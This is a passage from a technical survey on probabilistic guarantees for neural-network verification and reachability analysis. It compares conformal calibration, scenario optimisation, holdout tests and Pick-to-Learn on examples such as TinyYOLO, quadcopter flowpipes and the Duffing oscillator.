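If there is no overlap, NNV3 returns "UNSAT", the usual verification term for a property with no counterexample. In the deterministic mode this means that no input in the set can violate the property, while in the probabilistic mode it means that, with the stated confidence, at least the target fraction of inputs drawn from W satisfy it. A user who sees only "UNSAT" cannot tell which of these guarantees applies. Tumlin and colleagues point out that any analysis with a probabilistic step yields only a probabilistic verdict, even if its other steps are deterministic.

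The evaluation used TinyYOLO, an object detection network, with properties from a 2023 verification competition. It covered three of the 72 properties, chosen at random, each with a perturbation size of 1/255. With 9,230 calibration runs per property, the coverage and confidence were both 0.999. NNV3 returned UNSAT for all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds each on a desktop with 64 GB of RAM and a 32 GB GPU.

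Tumlin and colleagues reasonably call this a feasibility demonstration. Even if NNV3 could establish only 28 of the 72 properties, it would succeed on all three chosen at random about 5% of the time. For segmentation, they cite the earlier work on chest X-rays and describe it as substantially less conservative than exact methods, but exact methods are not conservative, since they return precisely the set of possible outputs.

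The probabilistic mode avoids the splitting that makes exact analysis slow, but its inflated star set needs more memory as the number of outputs grows. NNV3 also has to solve a linear program over this set for each output constraint in the property. A specification that constrains every pixel of a large segmentation mask would therefore be much harder to check this way than one about a few outputs. Comparing separate intervals, as in the BiSeNet experiments, avoids these linear programs but may leave more pixels unknown.

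## Systems that run over time

A network that steers a vehicle runs many times, and each steering command changes the position and speed that the network receives next. The analyst cannot simply chain guarantees for single runs, because calibration covers inputs drawn from W, and after the first step the inputs come from whatever distribution the vehicle and its controller produce. She therefore treats the whole trajectory as one output.

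The state of the system is described by n numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles. W is now a distribution over starting states. A simulator takes a starting state and returns the states at the next K time steps, possibly with random noise at each step. These n × K numbers form a trajectory, which replaces the vector of logits. The region for a trajectory is called a flowpipe and consists of one region per time step. Its coverage is the probability that a new trajectory stays inside it at every step.

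Neighbouring states on a trajectory depend on each other, but whole trajectories are independent if the simulator draws a new starting state and new noise for each one. So 40,000 trajectories of 50 steps contain two million states but count as only 40,000 samples.

### Calibrating each step separately

Suppose a vehicle drifts sideways by an independent, normally distributed amount at each of 20 steps, so its offset after k steps is the sum of k such amounts. At any one step, an interval extending 1.96 of the offset's standard deviations at that step on each side of zero contains the offset 95% of the time. But the offset stays within its intervals at all 20 steps only about 75% of the time. If the offsets at different steps were independent, the chance would be 36%. It is higher here because a vehicle that is outside its interval at step 12 is probably still outside at step 13, so the failures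 are concentrated in fewer runs.

The union bound does not account for this bunching. Adding 20 miss probabilities of 5% gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95% for the whole trajectory, the analyst has to limit the miss probability at each step to 0.25%. The marginal rule then needs at least 399 calibration trajectories instead of 19, and the intervals widen to 3.02 standard deviations, although 2.67 would be enough for this vehicle.

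With several state variables, each variable at each step is a separate component with its own interval. The marginal rule then requires at least nK/ε − 1 trajectories for a permitted miss rate of ε.

### Learning to predict the trajectory

In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated flowpipes component by component for systems that they could simulate but whose equations they treated as unknown. Their method has four steps:

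1. Simulate trajectories from starting states drawn from W, and train a small ReLU network to predict the next state from the current one.
2. Chain K copies of this network, so that they map a starting state to a predicted trajectory.
3. Pass the whole set of starting states through the chain with star sets, which gives a flowpipe for the predictions.
4. Simulate fresh trajectories, calibrate a bound on the prediction error in each component, and inflate the flowpipe by these bounds.

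The chain is a single deterministic map, so it can serve as the surrogate in the earlier inflation argument. An error in one link feeds into the next, but calibration compares the chain's predictions with complete simulated trajectories, so it measures the accumulated error. This error also includes noise, which no deterministic surrogate can predict, so the flowpipe would have to be wide enough to allow for the noise even if the network were perfect.

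The researchers tested the method on a car following another under adaptive cruise control, a quadcopter steered by a neural network, and Laub–Loomis, a biochemistry benchmark to which they added no noise. They plotted flowpipes for a target coverage of 99%. The table's last column gives the smallest calibration sample for which the union bound can support that target.

| System | State variables | Steps | Calibration trajectories | Minimum for 99% |
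|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 40,000 | 29,999 |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 50 | 40,000 | 59,999 |
| Laub–Loomis | 7 | 200 | 160,000 | 139,999 |

The quadcopter sample is too small. Each of its 600 components may miss only one trajectory in 60,000, so the marginal rule requires the 40,001st smallest of 40,000 errors, which does not exist. Using the largest error in each component instead would support a coverage of 98.5%. The paper's formula for the minimum sample size gives about twice the true requirement, and by that formula all three samples would be too small.

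The paper doesn't report observed coverage. For the car and the quadcopter, the researchers simulated 100,000 further trajectories and plotted their range against the flowpipe, one variable at a time. These plots help check the flowpipe's width, but they can't show coverage, because a trajectory can stay within the limits for each variable and still fall outside a star set that links the variables.

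Training took two to two and a half hours for each system. At the 99% target, the reachability analysis took about 10 seconds for the car, 7 for the quadcopter and 93 for Laub–Loomis. The researchers used exact star sets for the two vehicles and faster approximate ones for Laub–Loomis because of its longer horizon.

### The largest error along the trajectory

The plain box's score avoids a union bound here too. Each component j is one variable at one step. The analyst divides the size of the prediction error in each component by a width w_j fixed before calibration, and the trajectory's score is the largest of these normalised errors.

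Suppose a car's lateral position has widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 metres at three successive steps, and one calibration trajectory has errors of 0.05, 0.24 and 0.30 metres. Dividing each error by its width gives normalised errors of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.75, and the trajectory's score is the largest of these, 1.2. If calibration over many trajectories gives a threshold of 1.25, the flowpipe allows errors of up to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 metres, and its guarantee covers all three steps at once.

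In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues kept the components separate because position and velocity have different units, so a joint error would make no sense. Dividing the errors by the widths removes the units. It also allows larger errors at later steps, which is usually necessary because errors tend to grow along the trajectory.

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* uses this score for a quadcopter with 12 variables over 100 steps and a target of 99.99%. The union bound would require almost 12 million calibration trajectories for these 1,200 components, while the single score requires 9,999. The paper gives 24 million for the union bound because it uses the same doubled formula, but by either count the single score requires over a thousand times fewer trajectories.

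The widths and the surrogate both affect the size of the flowpipe, so the researchers train them together. Networks usually learn by minimising the mean squared error, which can leave a few trajectories with very large errors, and the threshold depends on exactly those trajectories. The new training objective adds a number q that tracks the required quantile of the scores, and minimises

q · (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_nK).

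This is the sum of the half-widths of the error box. Minimising q alone would be useless, because training could make every score tiny by making the widths huge. After training, the researchers take another sample and shrink each width as far as they can without raising the score of any trajectory in that sample. In their plots, training on the quantile gives a tighter flowpipe than training on the mean squared error.

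In three of the experiments, the test and calibration trajectories come from the same distribution. The table gives the share of 300,000 test trajectories whose scores were within the threshold, and the share of 10,000 that stayed inside the flowpipe. The second test uses fewer trajectories, probably because each check requires solving a linear program.

| System | Variables | Steps | Calibration trajectories | Target | Score within threshold | Inside flowpipe |
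|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic system | 2 | 50 | 10,000 | 95% | 95.05% | 96.31% |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 20,000 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Unstable oscillator | 2 | 50 | 30,000 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The periodic system is the most informative case. The score's coverage follows a beta distribution with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so 95.05% is about what we should expect. The flowpipe contains another 1.3% of trajectories, because an inflated region can cover more than its error box does.

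The results at 99.99% are harder to interpret. With no misses in 10,000 trials, we can rule out a miss rate above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but that is three times the permitted rate. For the quadcopter, the standard rule uses the second-largest of 20,000 scores. A sample of that size contains, on average, two trajectories from the most extreme 0.01%. It contains fewer than two 41% of the time, so the confidence that the error box reaches 99.99% coverage is only 59%. Using the largest of 69,075 scores would raise this to 99.9%. Simulating that many trajectories would take about eight minutes at the speed reported in the 2023 study, where 40,000 took 273 seconds.

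### Small networks and tilted error boxes

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) changes both the surrogate and the error box. The 2024 method trains one network to predict the entire trajectory, which avoids the errors that accumulate along a chain of predictions. For the quadcopter, this network has 1,200 outputs and a hidden layer of 400 neurons, and the researchers could analyse it only with approximate star sets. The new method trains a separate network for each segment of the trajectory, and each network predicts its segment directly from the starting state. With one segment per time step, the quadcopter needs 100 networks, each with a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. Exact star sets are practical at this size because far fewer neurons can split the set.

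Splitting the surrogate has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The method computes a star set for each segment and joins them without linking their coefficients, so the combined set allows the position at step 10 to come from one starting state and the position at step 11 from another. This could matter for a requirement that compares steps, such as a limit on how far the quadcopter moves in a tenth of a second, but it doesn't matter for one that applies to each step separately, such as staying out of a wall.

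Principal components replace the state variables as the axes of the error box. The older box has its centre at zero and its edges along the state variables. For each segment, PCA-DDReach computes the average and the covariance matrix of the training errors. It moves the centre of the box to the average and turns the edges to follow the principal components. If e is the vector of errors in a segment, ē their average and V the matrix of principal directions, the new coordinates are

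r = Vᵀ(e − ē),

and the score is the largest |r_j| / ω_j over all segments, where ω_j is the largest |r_j| in the training sample. Calibration then uses fresh trajectories as before.

Moving the centre of the box helps when a network's errors are biased. If the errors range from 0.1 to 0.5, an interval centred at zero must be 1.0 long to cover them, while one centred at 0.3 can be 0.4 long. Rotating the box helps when errors are correlated. For two normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, a rotated box with 95% coverage has an area of 8.7. With the same coverage, an ellipse has an area of 8.2 and a box along the original axes has an area of at least 15.4.

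The tilted box can still give a looser bound on a single variable. In the same example, its corners reach 2.68 standard deviations from the centre along each original axis, while the ordinary box extends at most 2.24. An analyst who only wants to bound the quadcopter's altitude might therefore get a tighter result without the rotation.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the 2024 quadcopter experiment with the same 20,000 calibration trajectories and target of 99.99%. They report a more accurate flowpipe and plot its range for each state variable next to the older flowpipe's, but give no widths or observed coverage. They changed the networks, the star-set technique, the centre and the axes all at once. Rotating the axes tends to widen the range of a single variable, so much of the improvement in those plots probably comes from the other changes.

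Analyzing the 100 small networks with exact star sets took 143 seconds in total, an average of 1.43 seconds each, compared with 160 seconds for the approximate analysis of the large network. Calibration time rose from 1.4 to 2.1 seconds. Training time fell more than analysis time. The large network took 124 minutes to train, while the small ones took an average of 39.6 seconds each, with 18 processors working in parallel. If each small network used one processor for those 39.6 seconds, training all 100 took about four minutes.

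The larger gain is a longer horizon. In another experiment, a quadcopter flies to a sequence of goals for five seconds, and the researchers compute its state 1,000 times per second. They analysed the last 4,501 of the 5,000 steps. To save time, they trained networks for only every tenth step and interpolated between neighbouring networks for the rest. The guarantee still holds because calibration includes the interpolation error. Computing the star sets took about 135 seconds, and calibration took 117 seconds. A union bound over separate intervals for the 54,012 components would have required about 540 million calibration trajectories instead of the 20,000 they used. They also analysed a car's powertrain with 27 variables over 4,000 steps, but had to return to approximate star sets because the set of starting states was too large.

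### Networks that represent the safe states

A flowpipe shows where a given set of starting states can lead. An engineer may instead want to know from which states a controller can keep the system safe. The backward reachable tube of an unsafe set, such as all collisions, contains every state from which the system will enter that set within a time limit, whatever the controller does. From any other state, a controller can keep the system safe at least until the time limit.

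Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, describes the tube with a value function V. Its definition uses a function l(x) that is positive when the state x is outside the unsafe set and zero or negative when x is inside. For several cars, l can be the smallest distance between any two of them minus the distance at which they collide. V(x) is the smallest l along the trajectory from x when the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible. A state x is safe exactly when V(x) > 0.

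V solves a partial differential equation, but the computation needed to solve it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes this method impractical beyond about five. DeepReach trains a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. This gives an estimate of V and a control policy that steers the system towards higher values of V. But the network makes errors, so some states it marks as safe may be unsafe.

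*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) estimates how common such states are. Lin and Bansal draw N independent states from the set S of all states where the network's value exceeds some level, simulate the learned policy from each one, and count the number k of trajectories on which l falls to zero or below. As with the flowpipe, each trajectory contributes one number, set by its worst moment. But here the threshold is already known to be zero, so the simulations estimate the coverage of a given set.

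Lin and Bansal state the safe fraction of S as

Beta(N − k, k + 1),

which is the earlier beta distribution with m = N and ℓ = N − k. The count k is a result of the sampling and not a rank fixed beforehand, so the calibration argument doesn't apply directly, but for a set S chosen in advance the classical confidence limit for a binomial proportion gives the same bound.

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that move at constant speed and control only their steering. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the system has nine state variables. Lin and Bansal simulated N = 3,684,118 states and found k = 731 unsafe ones, or 0.0198%. The bound on the unsafe fraction is the ε at which the earlier binomial sum, with m = N and m − ℓ = k, equals β, the permitted chance of failure.

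For β = 0.1, this gives ε = 0.0208%, so at least 99.979% of S is safe with 90% confidence. Lin and Bansal report the same figure. For β = 10⁻¹⁶, the value they use in their comparisons, ε rises to 0.0265%, and at least 99.973% of S is safe. With this many unsafe states in the sample, raising the confidence from 90% to near-certainty increases ε by only 0.006 percentage points.

The sample size is the smallest N for which finding no failures (k = 0) would be enough to certify that 99.999% of S is safe at β = 10⁻¹⁶. An earlier method by the same researchers could certify a set only if the sample from it contained no unsafe states, so a few network errors forced them to shrink S a great deal. In the three-car example, accepting a set that is 99.974% safe instead of 99.999% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, presumably as a share of the state space.

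Trying several levels for S and keeping the best one gives the bound more chances to fail, but β is so small that this hardly matters. For 1,000 levels fixed in advance, the chance that any of the bounds fails is at most 10⁻¹³.

The bound applies to the learned policy. A state counts as unsafe even if a better controller would have avoided the collision, so the fraction of S from which no controller could prevent a collision is no larger than the fraction that counts as unsafe. The unsafe states may cluster in difficult situations, and a driver who often starts in such situations would face a much higher risk than 0.03%.

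Because the simulations show where the network is wrong, Lin and Bansal also use them to improve it. They retrain the network to predict the smallest l that its policy actually achieves, weighting errors that overstate safety a thousand times more heavily than cautious errors. They then look for the largest set that is at least 99.99% safe at β = 10⁻¹⁶. For the three cars, retraining increased the set's volume only from 0.782 to 0.800. For a rocket that has to reach a landing zone, it increased the volume from 0.334 to 0.366. When they added zones that the rocket must not enter, the original network gave no set that met the requirement, while the retrained one gave a set with a volume of 0.19.

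## Scenario optimisation, holdout tests and tolerance limits compared

In calibration, the analyst fixes a rank beforehand and uses the sample to find the size of the region. Lin and Bansal instead fixed a set and counted the failures in it. Both approaches use the same binomial sum, as do Wilks's tolerance limits and scenario optimisation. The methods differ in what the analyst fixes before drawing the sample, which determines how many runs she needs and what she can claim afterwards.

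### The range of a single output

Wilks's two-sided tolerance limits are the smallest and largest outputs in n runs. For a network with one output, the analyst needs no centre, score or training sample.

The coverage of this interval follows from the gap argument for sorted scores. The transformed outputs cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and the tolerance limits leave out the first and last. The gaps are interchangeable, so the total length of the other n − 1 has the same distribution as that of the first n − 1, which is Beta(n − 1, 2). The mean coverage is (n − 1)/(n + 1), and the chance of falling short of the target is

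Pr[ coverage < 1 − ε ] = (1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n−1).

For ε = 0.05, this probability is 5.2% with 92 runs and just under 5% with 93, so 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes 93 runs. An upper limit alone takes 59, as does a calibrated interval whose centre comes from a separate sample. The two-sided interval needs 34 more because both its ends are estimated from the same sample.

### Finding safe inputs with tolerance limits

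*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses tolerance limits to map the regions of a network's input space where the network satisfies a safety property. Its program, ε-ProVe, first adds a layer that combines the network's outputs into one number, which is negative when the network violates the property. For instance, if the property requires output y₂ to be at least y₁, the number is y₂ − y₁.

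The program then draws 3,500 random inputs from a box of possible inputs and records the smallest and largest values of this number. It marks the box safe if the smallest is at least zero and unsafe if the largest is negative. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

Only the smallest value matters for a safe verdict, so the one-sided law applies. If more than 0.5% of the inputs in a box violate the property, the box passes with probability at most 0.995^3500, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The program could test about 41,000 boxes and still have a total chance of error below 0.1%. Marzari and colleagues derive the sample size from the number of boxes returned, but it should depend on the number tested, because a box that the program went on to split could also have passed by mistake. The 3,500 runs are probably still enough, since the largest result they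 tabulate has 2,462 safe boxes.

That result is for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find safe boxes filling 97.47% of the input domain, while sampling a million random inputs gave an estimate of 99.25% for the safe share. For a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 78.50% of the domain safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count gave 79.1% and took almost four hours. In two other tests, ε-ProVe marked the whole domain safe, and a deterministic verifier confirmed both results. Without that confirmation, "safe" would mean only that at most 0.5% of the inputs in each box violate the property.

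This guarantee covers the outputs in the property jointly because the added layer reduces them to a single number, so 3,500 runs suffice however many outputs the property involves. But the guarantee does not give the range of each output. If an analyst combined the smallest and largest recorded values of every output into a box, the one-output formula would no longer apply.

### Fitting every side of a box at once

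Suppose she builds such a box for p outputs from n runs. Add one new run and consider the box around all n + 1 output vectors. This box has 2p sides, and if the outputs are continuous, each side touches exactly one vector, so at most 2p vectors touch the box. The new vector lies outside the original box only if it is one of them. By exchangeability, the average missed fraction is at most 2p/(n + 1).

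This box is an example of scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering that chooses the smallest region of a given type that contains all the samples. A sample supports the region if removing it would change the solution. When the optimisation problem is convex and has d adjustable numbers, at most d samples can support the region. The chance of falling short of the target coverage is then at most the binomial sum

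Σ C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

A box has d = 2p adjustable numbers. For one output, the sum has the same two terms as Wilks's formula. The table compares the number of runs needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The last column excludes the training runs that calibration needs to determine the shape.

| Outputs | Sides of the box | Runs if one sample sets every side | Runs if calibration sets only the size |
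|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 93 | 59 |
| 2 | 4 | 153 | 59 |
| 5 | 10 | 311 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | about 41,500 | 59 |

For BiSeNet's 8,294,400 logits and a coverage of 0.999, the scenario bound would need more than 16 billion runs, because it allows for the worst case, in which a different run sets each side. If the analyst knew in advance that all the outputs rose and fell together, 93 runs would be enough for any number of outputs, because the same two runs would set every side.

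She could also use the union bound, which *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) states for general regions. For two outputs with equal shares, the union bound needs 221 runs, while the scenario bound needs 153.

Calafiore values the rule because it lets an engineer decide where to accept risk. In his example, a controller predicts four steps ahead and must keep an output below a limit, using margins calibrated on 120 trajectories. Giving the later steps more of the permitted 22% risk narrowed their margins and allowed an average input of 0.349. When those steps were given less, the average input fell to 0.237 and the violation rate fell from 1.7% to 0.25%. The joint score he used for comparison gave slightly tighter margins, which were equal at every step because he chose equal widths.

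### Discarding samples, and the link to calibration

A few outliers may make the smallest region around all the samples large, so scenario optimisation often lets the analyst discard k samples. Calafiore shows that the average missed fraction is then at most (k + d)/(n + 1), provided that removing any sample that is neither supporting nor discarded would leave the region unchanged. The bound holds because a new sample that lies outside the region must be either a supporting sample or a discarded one once it joins the other n.

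Discarding samples can increase the required sample size more for the two-level guarantee. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) give the bound for a general discarding rule in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. The binomial sum now runs to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k). For a box with four sides (d = 4) and ten discards (k = 10), this factor is 286, and the sample needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence grows from 153 to about 620.

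Calibration has only one adjustable number, the threshold t, so the factor is 1 and the sum runs from 0 to k. After fixing the score, the analyst looks for the smallest t that is at least as large as all but k of the m scores, which is the score of rank ℓ = m − k. O'Sullivan and colleagues use this to derive the conformal guarantees from scenario theory, and they show that the bound holds with equality for continuous scores. The two theories therefore give the same threshold, coverage and confidence when the analyst fixes the shape and k beforehand.

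### Fixing the region and counting the misses

In a holdout test, the analyst fixes the whole region, draws M fresh outputs and counts the number k that fall outside. Her upper limit on the missed fraction is the value e that solves

Pr[ Binomial(M, e) ≤ k ] = δ.

This is the Clopper–Pearson limit. With no misses in 59 outputs and δ = 0.05, it is 4.95%, so 59 outputs again support 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

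The limit is valid even though the analyst learns k only from the sample. It rises with k, so it lies below the true missed fraction only when k is unusually small. These small counts form a single lower tail of the binomial distribution, and the limit is defined so that this tail has probability at most δ. The analyst therefore does not need to correct for the number of possible counts.

A holdout test suits a region that the task prescribes, such as the states in which a vehicle stays on the road. Calibration suits an analyst who has a target coverage and can let the region grow to reach it. If she uses a holdout test instead and it doesn't confirm the target coverage, she has to enlarge the region and test it on fresh outputs.

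In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the Duffing oscillator, a system with two state variables whose motion can be chaotic. They divided 3,000 simulated end states between fitting a region and testing it, with δ = 10⁻⁹. An even split gave a limit of 1.8%. With only 10 states for testing, the limit was 87.4%, the lowest possible with 10 test states at this confidence. With only 10 for fitting, the region was too small and the limit was 77.6%.

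They compared these results with "wait-and-judge", a version of scenario optimisation that fits the region to all 3,000 states and derives the bound from the number of supporting samples. It gave a region of about the same size but a bound of 3.5%, and took 22 minutes instead of 10 to 15 seconds because it solves the optimisation problem again after removing each sample. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the best split gave a bound of 1.9% and wait-and-judge gave 5.1%. Picking the best of nine splits makes the stated confidence slightly too high, but at δ = 10⁻⁹ the total chance of failure is still at most 9 × 10⁻⁹.

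### Choosing the rank after seeing the misses

Lin and Bansal derived their safety bound in two ways. In the conformal derivation, they counted k unsafe states among N and set the nominal error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1), which makes the rank depend on the count. Dietrich and colleagues call this incorrect in their 2026 comparison. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the same objection, as do Coppola and Mazo in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025).

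The objection to the derivation is right. Suppose an analyst draws 59 outputs, finds k outside her region, and shrinks the region until it just reaches the largest score still inside. If she then quotes the Clopper–Pearson limit for k misses with δ = 0.05, the probability that the shrunken region's miss rate exceeds this limit can reach about 9%. Spreading δ over all the possible counts, as Dietrich and colleagues do, would make the claim valid. The limit would also be valid without this correction if she kept the original region.

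Coppola and Mazo explain why a guarantee for a calibrated region gives little information about a fixed one. If the score is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, the calibrated region can only be the safe states or the whole space. If the safe states are too few to meet the target, the region meets it only in draws where it is the whole space. The guarantee remains true, but it doesn't bound the share of unsafe states. To bound that share, they recommend the classical binomial limits.

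Lin and Bansal's figure of 99.979% safe states, with 90% confidence, is still valid as a holdout bound, provided that the set S does not depend on the states used to test it. This is because their final claim is about the original S, which they did not shrink, and their formula for ε is the Clopper–Pearson formula.

Their search for the largest set at a given safety level tests several candidates, but correcting for this makes little difference, even at 90% confidence. Correcting for ten candidates would raise the limit on the unsafe share only from 0.0208% to 0.0216%.

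### Whether calibration needs more samples

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that calibration needs more data than a holdout test or scenario optimisation to give a two-level guarantee. They base this on ellipsoids fitted to 1,500 end states of the Duffing oscillator, with δ = 10⁻⁹.

They compared calibration with the holdout test by averaging each method's limit on the missed fraction over 50 trials. With 1,500 test states, the limit was 2.26% for the holdout test and 2.80% for calibration. With 15,000, the limits were 0.73% and 0.84%. Calibration's limit is higher because it includes a correction for choosing the rank after counting the misses. For example, five misses among 1,500 states give a limit of 2.2% with δ = 10⁻⁹ and 2.8% with the corrected δ = 10⁻⁹/1,501. An analyst who fixed the rank beforehand would not need the correction, so the experiment measures how much higher the limit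 is when calibration is used for a job that suits a holdout test.

They correctly note that conformal calibration and scenario optimisation give the same region if both leave the same number of scores above the threshold. They also give a recipe for a sample size and target at which this happens, but it has no useful solution. The recipe equates the rank from the marginal rule with the rank from an approximate formula for the number of discards. At δ = 10⁻⁹, these agree only when ε times the sample size is about 0.02. The marginal rule then requires a score beyond the largest one, and the formula gives a negative number of discards.

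Dietrich and colleagues found the equations numerically unstable and compared the methods at chosen sample sizes instead. With 72,347 states, the two regions were nearly identical. With 1,047 states, calibration reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 3.2 and scenario optimisation reduced it by 0.2. The table shows the results of the binomial sum for the smaller sample and a target coverage of 95%.

| Rule for 1,047 states | Scores above the threshold | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
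|---|---|---|
| Calibration with the marginal rule | 51 | 46% |
| Scenario optimisation with the approximate formula | 6 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Exact binomial sum, for either method | 15 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The regions differ because the researchers set the ranks by different rules. The marginal rule aims for 95% coverage on average, but the sample size of 1,047 ensures only that coverage stays within five percentage points of that, so the guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁹ is for 90% coverage. The approximate formula is too conservative, discarding fewer scores than the exact sum allows. If both methods used the exact sum, they would each leave 15 scores above the threshold and return the same region.

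The two methods also have the same minimum sample size, which is 405 states for 95% coverage with δ = 10⁻⁹ if the threshold is the largest score. The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's advice that one-dimensional scenario optimisation makes an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples. The paper's advice to use a holdout test is better founded when the region is already good. The fitted ellipsoid missed far less than 5%, so an analyst who only wanted to know its coverage had no reason to shrink it.

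### Learning and certifying on the same data

Calibration and holdout tests both set some samples aside. Pick-to-Learn uses every sample to choose the region and to certify it. Starting from an initial region, it repeats three steps:

1. Check whether all the samples not yet picked lie inside the region.
2. If some lie outside, pick the one that fits worst and add it to a training list.
3. Fit the region again to the training list.

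The algorithm stops when every unpicked sample lies inside the region. The bound on the missed fraction depends on how many samples the algorithm picked. If it picked few, the region contains many samples that took no part in fitting it, which is evidence that it will contain new ones too. Because the algorithm chose which samples to pick after seeing all of them, the bound must be larger than a holdout limit for the same number of unpicked samples.

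Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues compared the three approaches on the Duffing oscillator in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. Each method used 2,000 end states, δ = 0.01 and a Christoffel polynomial of degree 10. Pick-to-Learn used 200 of the states for its initial region and gave an average bound of 3.4% on the missed fraction. The researchers set the other two methods to give a similar or better bound. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times and measured the true missed fraction on 500,000 new states each time.

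Pick-to-Learn produced the smallest region, with an average area of 0.362, compared with 0.410 for calibration and 0.405 for the holdout test. It also had the lowest average missed fraction, at 0.7%, compared with 2.3% and 2.7%. The other methods had an advantage, because the researchers tried nine ways of dividing the data for each and kept the best. They note that this lowers the formal confidence for calibration from 99% to 91%.

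Paccagnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of the data, since all three methods fit the same kind of polynomial. But Pick-to-Learn also fits it to different points. It picks the states that fit worst, which tend to lie near the edge of the reachable set, and this may help the polynomial follow that edge. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but one could separate them by picking points the same way from a training sample and then calibrating the result on fresh states.

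Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) also apply Pick-to-Learn to optimal control, safe synthesis and robust control in a longer paper with the same main title. The method is most attractive where each sample requires a physical experiment. But an analyst can generate as many fresh outputs from a trained network as she has time to run, so setting some aside for calibration takes only computing time. Pick-to-Learn has to refit the region after every pick and gives its bound only when it stops, so she cannot fix the coverage in advance as she can with calibration.

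## Reused samples, dependent samples and uneven coverage

Pick-to-Learn can fit and certify a region on the same samples because its bound accounts for the reuse. The binomial formula for calibration, however, computes a confidence from m, ℓ and ε that is wrong if the runs are not fresh and independent, or if the analyst calibrated several times and kept the result she preferred.

### Calibrating on the training outputs

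In the box score, each width τ_k is the largest deviation of any training output in coordinate k, so no training output can score above 1. If the analyst calibrates on these same outputs, the threshold is at most 1 whatever rank she uses, although new outputs can score higher.

In the earlier two-output example, the five training outputs have scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Using the largest score as the threshold gives a box from 6 to 14 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 5 in the second. Two of the nine fresh outputs, (12, 5.2) and (15, 4.6), lie outside it.

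The error grows with the dimension. Suppose an output has 1,000 independent coordinates, and the analyst uses the same 8,000 runs to set both the widths and the threshold. A new output has about a 1 in 8,001 chance of exceeding the width in any given coordinate. It stays within all 1,000 widths with probability (8,000/8,001)^1000, or 88%, so the box misses about 12% of new outputs. The formula, applied to the second-largest score, would put the miss rate at no more than 0.1%, with 0.997 confidence. With 10,000 coordinates, the box would miss 71% of new outputs.

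Many scores of exactly 1 are a warning sign of this mistake. In the case with 1,000 coordinates, about 940 of the 8,000 runs set at least one width and so have that score. A small holdout test would also reveal the mistake, since 59 fresh runs would almost certainly include a miss.

Separate samples solve the problem because the score is then a fixed function and the calibration scores are independent, as Huang and colleagues state in their proof.

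Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses the whole sample for both purposes. For every candidate output, it adds the candidate to the sample, recomputes the scores and checks how the candidate ranks. The marginal guarantee still holds because the candidate influences the shape as much as the other outputs do. In 2012 Vovk left open whether a two-level guarantee also holds. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) showed that it can fail without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this is essentially because the scores all depend on the same sample, so they are not independent.

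### Runs that are not independent

A programming error can make runs dependent. Suppose eight processors each run a network 1,000 times, but all start their random number generators from the same seed. The 8,000 scores are then eight copies of the same 1,000. The second-largest score equals the largest, and the chance that its coverage falls below 0.999 is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The confidence that coverage is at least 0.999 is therefore 63%, not the 99.7% that the formula gives for 8,000 independent scores.

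Dependence can also come from a condition that all the runs share. Suppose a simulator draws one wind for a whole batch of flights. The wind adds the same amount, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, to every score in the batch, and each flight adds its own amount between 0 and 1. If the wind adds 30, every calibration score lies between 30 and 31, however many flights the analyst simulates. Her region contains nearly all further flights in that wind but only about 30% of flights across all winds. Coverage across all winds reaches 95% only if the batch's wind is among the strongest 5% or so, so the confidence in 95% coverage is about 5% for any sample size.

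Further flights in the same wind are exchangeable with the calibration flights, so the marginal guarantee holds for them. The beta distribution also holds for them because the flights are independent once the wind is fixed. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) studies this kind of setting, where the calibration scores and all later scores form a single exchangeable sequence. Coverage in that wind can differ from coverage across all winds. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the two-level guarantee requires the sample quantiles to concentrate near the true quantiles, and exchangeability alone doesn't ensure this.

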